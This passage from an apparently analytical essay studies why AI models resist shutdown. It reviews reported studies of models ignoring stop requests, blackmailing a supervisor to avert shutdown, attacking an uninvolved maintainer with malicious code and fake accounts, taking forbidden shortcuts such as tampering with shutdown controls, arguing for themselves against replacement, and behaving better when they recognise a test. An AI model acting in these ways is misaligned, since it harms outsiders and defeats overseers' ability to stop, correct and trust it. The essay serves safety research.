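| Kimi K3 | 0.3 / 11.0 | 3.9 / 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 / 6.7 | 1.1 / 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 / 3.7 | 0 / 23.0 | 0 |

These results mostly support Thorstad. When they had a signature to check, four of the seven models complied at least 98.9% of the time for every source.

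Scores also depend heavily on the details of the test. With the same weights, Claude Fable 5 ignored none of the stop requests on Terminal-Bench when it could check the signature and 23% when it couldn't. Ignoring some of those requests may have been sensible caution, since Fable 5 also obeyed only one of the 32 stop requests hidden in files.

On SWE-chat, however, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request's signature and confirmed that it was genuine. All of these failures came from Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. Clearer requests help a lot, but they may help some models less than they helped the three that Google DeepMind tested.

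Biyani and colleagues had another AI model classify the reasons the tested models gave for carrying on. On Terminal-Bench, the model claimed that the request looked suspicious in 39% of the failures and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-bench, it gave no reason in more than half of the failures. When one order to stop mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, Kimi sped up: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, in nearly a fifth of the failures, the model accepted the order but chose the option to postpone it, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

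The classification had no category for a model's wish to keep existing. A reply that gave only that reason would have counted as "other", which made up 8% to 17% of the failures, depending on the source. Stated reasons aren't necessarily the real ones, but these give little support to the idea that models ignored the requests in order to survive.

ShutdownMod starts when the request arrives, so it can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send one. It also studies only goals given to the agent as part of its task, so it could miss a model that protects a goal acquired in training.

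### Results by developer

Three developers have models in both the older and the newer tests. The older test of Anthropic's models was a set of fictional scenarios. In the best-known one, Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

| Developer | Model and release | Test | Result |
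|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | Mathematics problems | Resisted in 88–95% of runs, or 2% with an instruction to comply |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | Mathematics problems | Resisted in 88–95% of runs, or 0% with an instruction to comply |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Test changed: ShutdownMod | At most 0.3%, or 3.7% without a signature check |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | Mathematics problems | Resisted in 88–95% of runs, or 2–72% with an instruction to comply |
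| xAI | Grok 4.6, 2026 | Test changed: ShutdownMod | At most 0.4%, or 7.3% without a signature check |
| Anthropic | Claude 4, May 2025 | Fictional scenarios | Threatened blackmail to prevent shutdown |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Fictional scenarios | Anthropic withheld the full results |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Test changed: ShutdownMod | At most 0.1%, or 23% without a signature check |

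Only the first two rows compare successive models on the same test, and they show no clear change. The later figures are far lower, but they may not reflect an improvement because the tests differ. In ShutdownMod, a model responds to a direct order, whereas in the mathematics test it had to work out what a warning meant for its unfinished task.

For xAI, even the direction of the change depends on which Grok 4 instruction is used for comparison. Grok 4.6's highest rate, 7.3%, is far below Grok 4's 72% but slightly above the 2% that Grok 4 reached when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. ShutdownMod's requests are arguably closer to that stricter instruction, since most of them tell the agent to stop all activity immediately.

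### Attacks by successive Claude and GPT models

A better comparison across recent generations exists for a related behavior, attacking people outside the assigned task. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines the causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

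*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models in the same 100 simulated scenarios. Each model received a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

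| Model | Release | Attacked an outsider | Called its tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before June 2026 | 8% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 60% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | Before GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | Under 10% |
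| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 32% | 89% |

The attack rate fell sharply among Claude models after Mythos 5 and rose among OpenAI's. Small differences mean little, since Mythos 5.1's 0.3% is one attack in 300 runs, and Opus 5.5's zero, also from 300 runs, is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Opus 4.8 reached its context limit in 153 of 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often if it had been able to continue.

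Anthropic's own evaluations had not predicted Mythos 5's result. Its system card for Mythos 5 describes the model's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models. The card for Opus 5 agrees better with AISI's test, since Anthropic's automated audit found Opus 5 to be the most aligned model so far. Although its models' test scores were improving, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" when Mythos 5.1 came out, because the incidents had made it less certain. It kept the estimate at "low" for Opus 5.5.

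One of AISI's experiments comes close to testing an instruction to stop, although it involved an attack on an outsider rather than resistance to shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original incident in a simulation and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work. After 16 edits made clear that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. When they asked it directly, the model usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person. A model's answers about whether it would accept shutdown could be equally poor evidence of what it does in the middle of a long task.

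### Real improvement or test recognition

The newer Claude models also recognized the purpose of the simulations much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs and identified one 45% of the time when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards. The researchers therefore can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

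A simple calculation shows why both fit. Let *a* be the rate at which a model attacks when it doesn't suspect an alignment test, and *ρ* the share of runs in which it does suspect one. If a suspicious model never attacks, then

*measured rate* = *a*(1 − *ρ*)

Mythos 5's measured rate of 60% and suspicion in 2% of runs imply that *a* was about 61%. Opus 5's measured rate of 1% could have come about in very different ways:

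| Change from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 | Attack rate when unsuspicious (*a*) | Share of runs with suspicion (*ρ*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the disposition changed | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Both changed | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Only recognition changed | 61% | 98.4% | 1% |

In the last case, a user whose work didn't resemble a test would be no safer than before. That case would seem to require the model to suspect a test in nearly every run, so some real improvement is likely. But suspicion may arise mainly when an attack becomes tempting. If it occurred only in runs that would otherwise have ended in an attack, suspicion in about 60% of runs could explain the whole fall.

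The reasons models gave for not attacking don't settle the question either. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but one would expect this reasoning both from a better model and from one that suspects it is being tested. GPT-5.5's reasons are more informative. It never attacked, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles. Its successors' higher attack rates may therefore partly reflect greater skill at getting past such obstacles, rather than greater willingness to attack.

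The trend at OpenAI is harder to interpret because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may think an attack harms nobody, which could make its score too high. Suspecting an alignment test may have the opposite effect, since it gives the model a reason to behave well. GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs, and might have attacked less often if it had believed they were real. Even so, the attacks were outside the scope of its instructions. The belief can also be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI has found reasoning about simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

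Anthropic had already left a gap in its series of results in 2025 because a model appeared to recognize the tests. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that it was withholding full results from its fictional scenarios of blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognized tests when it didn't say so. A low score would have meant little, so the gap is more informative than a score would have been.

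Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without saying so in its written reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Counting only written suspicions, as AISI did, can therefore underestimate *ρ*. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests more often than earlier models and also did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, the same combination as in AISI's comparison.

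Shutdown tests may be especially easy to recognize because real operators rarely send stop requests. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The recorded SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 without the stop request and 0.79 with it. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored 0.95 or more with the request. The same two models gave real deployment transcripts an average of 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real use.

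Models did not resist shutdown more often on these more natural tests. The overall rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, between 0.8% on SWE-bench and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. This is mildly reassuring, but the three sources also used different interfaces and scoring rules, and a model might notice signs of a test that the judges missed.

A disposition can also stay hidden even when the model doesn't recognize tests. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small model to argue against its own shutdown only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. They then tried ten standard methods for eliciting hidden behavior, collecting 100 answers with each. The model showed signs of the disposition no more often than a control model that lacked it.

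A different method did tell the two models apart. Kane and colleagues trained both on open examples of shutdown avoidance while allowing only about 5% of the weights to change, and the model with the hidden disposition learned the behavior faster. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, which is an advantage over ordinary testing, but does have to guess which behavior to look for. The method has not yet been shown to work in a realistic audit of a frontier model.

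### Why a trend doesn't identify selection

If shutdown resistance fell from one of a developer's models to the next, on an unchanged test that neither model recognized, the developer might have chosen a less resistant checkpoint, or trained the resistance out of a checkpoint it chose for other reasons. That checkpoint might even have been the most resistant candidate, as in the example of the imaginary laboratory with four checkpoints. Outsiders can't tell from the scores of released models how much selection and retraining each contributed. They would also need scores for the rejected candidates, which they lack even for GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved.

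Release dates also don't show which models descend from which. In order of release, the Claude models in AISI's tests had attack rates of 8%, 60%, 1%, 0.3% and 0%. If Opus and Mythos models form separate lineages, the same figures form one steady decline, from 8% to 1% to 0%, and one sudden fall, from 60% to 0.3%. The comparison doesn't show which earlier weights, data or methods each model inherited.

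After Mythos 5, the attack rate fell from 60% to about 1% within roughly three months. A drop that fast seems more like the effect of new training than of gradual selection, but it isn't decisive evidence. A developer could also have produced it by selecting one candidate model that already attacked only about 1% of the time. Screening with a test that some models recognize can also make scores improve much faster than behavior, as it did in the imaginary laboratory.

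Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that selection may have acted earlier, during training. Mythos 5's faulty arguments that the maintainer was simulated all supported continuing with the task. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared. They suspect that training favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish. If so, the same pressure could produce shutdown resistance even in a model that never values its own survival, because the model would find reasons to think that an order to stop was fake, mistaken or meant for somebody else. This explanation would fit Biyani and colleagues' results from Terminal-Bench, where models that carried on most often said that the request looked suspicious. However, those results would also fit honest caution about forged requests, and AISI has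 no access to the training data that could support its suspicion.

The opposite trends at Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence against a simple version of Hendrycks's argument, in which competition by itself pushes models toward ignoring limits. The two companies compete for many of the same customers, so under that version both companies' attack rates should rise. Differences in how the companies train and screen their models seem to matter more over a period this short. But the measured trends may be misleading, since one kind of recognition could have lowered the scores of recent Claude models while another raised GPT-6 Astra's. Identifying the causes would take experiments that vary training, selection and recognition separately.

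## Measurements that would separate the explanations

A model might avoid shutdown because selection favored that disposition, because selection for capability produced it as a side effect, because the model learned it from human text, or because the model reasons at run time that staying on would help it achieve a goal. These four explanations predict different results when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

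| Explanation | Capability held fixed | Task gives no reason to stay on | Text about AI removed from pretraining | Developers change what they select on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for the disposition | Developers still tend to keep the more resistant candidates | Resistance mostly remains | The first generation may resist less, but resistance still rises afterwards | The rise stops once resistance no longer helps a model get kept |
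| Correlated response | Kept and rejected candidates resist equally | Depends on what links resistance to capability | Little change, unless such text creates the link | The rise stops once selection for capability stops |
| Human text | Kept and rejected candidates resist equally | Resistance remains, especially in situations that resemble the text | Resistance falls | Little change, unless developers select on resistance |
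| Instrumental reasoning | Kept and rejected candidates resist equally on the same task | Resistance disappears | Little change | Little change while models can still reason about unfinished tasks |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. Training text and instrumental reasoning explain why a model resists at all, while selection explains why resistance becomes more common across generations.

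Some of the predictions are also less certain than they seem. Selection might favor only a habit of working until a task is finished. That habit would disappear if the task were removed, as would instrumental reasoning, so an experiment that varied only the task could not distinguish the two explanations.

### Records of kept and rejected checkpoints

Suppose a developer has recorded the capability and shutdown resistance of every checkpoint it considered, in standard deviations, and the two traits have a correlation *ρ* among the candidates. Solving Lande and Arnold's first relation for the selection gradients gives

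*β*꜀ = (*S*꜀ − *ρS*ᵣ) / (1 − *ρ*²)

*β*ᵣ = (*S*ᵣ − *ρS*꜀) / (1 − *ρ*²)

The numerator of the second formula is the resistance of the kept checkpoints minus the amount that their capability alone would lead one to expect. With *ρ* = 0.5, three sets of records could look like this:

| Differentials (capability, resistance) | Gradients (capability, resistance) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | Resistance only came along with capability |
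| 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 | The developer's choices favored resistance itself |
| 1, 0.3 | 1.13, −0.27 | The developer's choices went against resistance |

In all three cases the kept checkpoints are more resistant than average, even in the last one, where the developer was selecting against resistance.

If the developer keeps one checkpoint per decision, it would need records of about 33 independent decisions for a gradient of 0.4 to be twice its standard error. Few companies choose the basis for a new model that many times, though decisions about intermediate checkpoints and training recipes would add to the total.

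Unmeasured traits are a bigger problem. Suppose the developer values persistence, a tendency to keep working through obstacles. Persistence has a correlation of 0.8 with resistance and 0.4 with capability, and the true gradients are 0.8 for capability, 0.5 for persistence and zero for resistance. The differentials for capability and resistance are then exactly 1 and 0.8, as in the second row of the table. An analysis that omitted persistence would wrongly conclude that the developer's choices favored resistance itself. A different missing trait could hide real selection for resistance.

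Noise in the capability score has a similar effect. If the developer selects only on real capability, but 30% of the variance in the recorded score is noise, the estimated gradient for resistance is about 0.18 instead of zero. Resistance appears to be selected because it helps predict the capability that the score missed. The records should therefore cover everything the developer considered when choosing, including staff impressions.

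If resisting directly raised the task score, better records won't help, and the developer will have to alter a checkpoint's resistance while changing little else. Davaripour studies a method for this on a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by trying to shift its choices between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios without changing its answers to unrelated questions.

### Random, replicate and reversed lineages

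Biologists often avoid the weaknesses of old records by running evolution experiments. In *Experimental Evolution*, Kawecki, Lenski and colleagues (2012) define this approach as studying how populations evolve under conditions that an experimenter imposes. They exclude breeding experiments in which someone picks the parents by their traits, because that decides in advance which traits matter. In experimental evolution, selection can act on any trait that affects fitness, including traits the experimenter didn't anticipate.

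Researchers could start many lineages from one open model, train several variants in each generation, and build the next generation on one of them. Suppose resistance normally rises by 0.2 standard deviations per generation when they select on task scores. This could happen because successors inherit resistance together with capability (*G*ᵣ꜀ = 0.2, *β*ᵣ = 0). It could also happen because ignoring stop requests improves the score (*G*ᵣ꜀ = 0, *G*ᵣᵣ = 0.5, *β*ᵣ = 0.4). The following regimes would distinguish the two, leaving aside any direct effect of retraining:

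| How the researchers choose | Change in resistance if it is linked to capability | Change in resistance if resisting raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, with stop requests during tasks | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Best score, with no stop requests | +0.2 | 0 |
| Worst score, with no stop requests | −0.2 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 |

The random lineages would measure the effect of retraining, as the neutral condition did in the arithmetic markets.

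Each regime needs several lineages because chance alone makes lineages diverge. Kawecki and colleagues describe an experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* under the same conditions. Only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and it took 31,000 generations. Kawecki and colleagues therefore count each population as one replicate. Similarly, a thousand shutdown tests on one lineage measure that lineage precisely but count as only one observation of the regime's effect.

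Pilgrim and colleagues followed this rule by comparing runs instead of individual agents. In eight of the ten runs of their token market, all 20 final agents descended from one founder, so counting each agent as a separate observation would have been misleading.

If half of the variance in resistance is inherited and each lineage keeps one variant per generation, chance shifts a lineage's resistance by about 0.7 standard deviations per generation, or 1.6 over five generations. Selection for a linked trait shifts it by 1 standard deviation over the same five generations. Comparing selected lineages with random ones would take about 20 lineages per regime for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing lineages selected for the best scores with lineages selected for the worst would take about five per regime, because the expected difference is twice as large. Selection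 for the worst scores is therefore worth including, even though developers would not want to use the resulting models.

Biologists also freeze the ancestors, where they can, and later test them side by side with their descendants. This is easy to do with model weights, and it would avoid the differences between tests that make existing shutdown results so hard to compare. Before the comparison, biologists raise all the populations in a common environment for a generation or more, so that they don't mistake the effects of the parents' living conditions for evolution. The equivalent for models is to use the same system prompt, tools and memory in every test.

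Correlated responses can be useful. For decades, vaccine developers weakened viruses by growing them in other species or in artificial media, where adapting to the new conditions made them less harmful to humans. Selection for some kinds of capability could likewise reduce shutdown resistance. But Kawecki and colleagues describe correlated responses that reversed during long experiments with fruit flies, so a trend across five generations of models might not continue over the next fifty.

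Selection in a laboratory can also favor traits that don't help elsewhere. Fruit flies selected to survive starvation became less active, which saved energy until the experimenters fed them again. In the wild, hungry flies often do better by searching for food. Agents bred in an artificial office could similarly evolve to respond to requests to stop in ways that would be useless or harmful to them in real work.

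### The same weights with different goals

Giving one model different goals holds its capability, training data and ancestry fixed, so any difference in behavior must come from the situation. Three versions of a task would be especially informative about shutdown resistance: one where the agent still has work to do when the stop request arrives, one where it has finished, and one where the operator's goal is to free the computer, so stopping completes the task.

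If an agent resists shutdown for instrumental reasons, it should resist only in the first version and stop promptly in the last. If it has a fixed tendency to stay on, it should show some resistance in all three. Marklund and colleagues describe a mechanism in which an agent gets credit for steps toward shutdown, which would produce an agent that keeps preparing to stop but never does. The instructions about the operator's authority should be identical in all three versions because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out, staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting human preferences.

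*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, such as submitting an analysis before a virtual machine shuts down. Each task had an authorized procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The researchers varied the circumstances and ran each version 210 times.

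| Version of the tasks | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with the authorized procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

When a permitted shortcut didn't help, models took it less often, by 7.6 percentage points. Blocking the authorized procedure raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts by 15.7 points. A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 cases, and in 74 of them the model had tried the authorized procedure first. If these models had a strong fixed drive to take such actions, it should have appeared even when the actions were useless.

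This is good evidence that usefulness matters, but it doesn't show that the models reasoned about usefulness, because a habit of trying whatever finishes the task would produce the same figures. Most of the tasks had little to do with an agent's own survival, and the researchers avoided dramatic threats of replacement, so the tests could have missed a drive that responds only to such threats. The results also depend heavily on the model. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts across all versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each.

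*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the same task in two roles. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company could replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model advised the company once as the current system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended itself in both roles. The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

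This result could reflect a fixed tendency, because the models had no unfinished work to protect. However, a model that argues for whichever side it represents would score 100%. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by also asking each model for advice as a neutral outsider. The models' advice as the candidate usually matched their neutral advice, but the most biased models often gave different advice as the current system. The bias therefore lies mainly in opposing replacement, though a model could have learned from fiction that an AI facing replacement behaves this way.

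The wording of the scenario also affected the rate. Describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% in one Qwen model and from 33.2% to 16.7% in the reasoning version of that model. Saying that the scenario was an evaluation lowered the reasoning model's rate almost as much, to 19.7%, so models recognizing that they are being tested may explain part of these results. The reasoning model's rate also varied widely between runs.

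In another test, models appeared under their own names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although the Claude model had stronger results. A model that advises companies this way could help its own lineage without prolonging its own service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with worse scores, so a low self-preservation rate doesn't always mean good judgment.

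### Why related models are not independent data

Migliarini and colleagues also list each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so their data can be used to check whether self-preservation rises with capability. The correlation between the two is about −0.2 across all 23 models and about +0.1 without the two weakest. Neither figure means much, partly because the models come from only ten developers, and seven of the models are OpenAI's.

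*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) explained this problem to biologists. Suppose a researcher compares brain and body size in eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. A standard test uses six degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after fitting a line. Because close relatives resemble each other, the real number is nearer two. In a worse example, 40 species in two groups amount to only about three independent points, and a standard test gives a significant relationship that doesn't exist within either group. Choosing the species at random or using a test based on ranks doesn't fix the problem.

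The same applies to AI models. Laufer and colleagues found that models on Hugging Face are more alike the closer they are on the family tree. Ten variants of one open model are therefore closer to one independent observation than to ten.

Felsenstein's solution is to compare relatives with each other. The difference between two sister species reflects only what has happened since they split, so differences within separate pairs are independent. Comparing the averages of related pairs adds more independent differences, for a total of seven from eight species. The researcher must know the family tree and the lengths of its branches to use this method.

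A rough version is possible with Migliarini and colleagues' data. Their table includes a smaller and a larger model with the same reasoning setting for each of Qwen3, Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all four pairs, the more capable model has the lower self-preservation rate. All four would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so this is only a hint that capability and self-preservation don't rise together. Across OpenAI's successive GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 chat models, GPQA scores rose each time, but self-preservation rates showed no steady trend, going from 32% to 20% to 61%.

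Outsiders can partly reconstruct models' family trees when developers don't publish them. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers relationships by comparing models' responses to the same prompts. For some models from the French company Mistral, it recovered a tree very close to the true one, apart from the root. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests a method on 25 trees of fine-tuned models that the researchers built themselves, so they knew the true structure. Commercial models are harder to trace because they may have several ancestors.

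Felsenstein allowed an exception for traits that adjust to current conditions almost at once. Ancestry leaves no trace in such traits, so related species can count as separate data points. Retraining that completely reset shutdown resistance in every generation would also remove the influence of ancestry, but models from one developer would still resemble each other if they were retrained the same way.

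### Pretraining without text about AI

The most direct test of the human-text explanation is to remove the text and train again, as Tice and colleagues did. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which covered AI in general and hostile nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filtered and unfiltered models averaged 0.48 and 0.49 on capability tests, so the experiment also held capability nearly fixed.

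Whether post-training can undo the effect of documents about misaligned AI depends on when the model sees those documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices in scenarios like those in the added documents. The figures after post-training are for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
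| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added only near the end | 74% | 43% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before post-training and by 6 afterwards. With other system prompts, the reduction after post-training ranged from about 4 to 10 points. Documents the model saw only in about the last 1% of its training still had a clear effect after post-training.

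Nobody selected among candidate models in this experiment, so text alone can evidently produce some misaligned choices, though the scenarios weren't only about shutdown. But text about AI can't fully explain these models' choices, because the filtered model still chose the misaligned action more than a quarter of the time. Its training data included plenty of text about humans who want to survive, and some of its choices may have been little better than guesses between two options.

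Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They put the cost of a complete run at about $35,000. Training ten filtered and ten unfiltered models would cost about $700,000, which is a lot for a university but very little for a large developer. Experiments that add documents near the end of training are much cheaper to repeat because the runs can share most of their training.

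Running selection on both filtered and unfiltered models would be even more informative. If resistance rose as fast over several generations in filtered lineages as in unfiltered ones, the rise would not require text about AI, even if such text explained how much the first models resisted.

Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail in fictional shutdown scenarios originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also said that its post-training at the time had made the behavior neither worse nor better. This explanation is plausible given Tice and colleagues' results. But Anthropic also reported that it had reduced the behavior by teaching Claude why it was wrong, and a successful remedy doesn't identify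 the cause. Testing a version of Claude pretrained without such text would provide much stronger evidence. OpenAI considers the same hypothesis, that depictions of misaligned AI in training text make agents behave that way, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*

### What outsiders can test and what only developers know

| Measurement | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Gradients from kept and rejected checkpoints | Only developers, unless they share their records |
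| Whether changing resistance changes a developer's choice | Only developers for their own procedures; outsiders could imitate a procedure with open models |
| Random, replicate and reversed lineages | Outsiders, with small open models |
| The same weights with different goals | Anyone who can run the model as an agent |
| Comparisons between related models | Outsiders for open models; developers for closed models with unpublished ancestry |
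| Pretraining on filtered text | Outsiders for small models; developers for the largest |

Outsiders can learn a good deal about what could make resistance more common, but they can't determine what is happening inside a particular company. That depends on which candidate models the company considers, what tasks it trains them on and why it chooses one over another.

A developer could share the necessary records without releasing any weights. For each selection decision, the records would list every candidate's capability scores and shutdown test results, which candidate the developer kept, and which of its weights, data or methods the developer reused in the next model. The developer would need to run the shutdown tests on every candidate before choosing one. If the records were commercially sensitive, an outside auditor could hold them.
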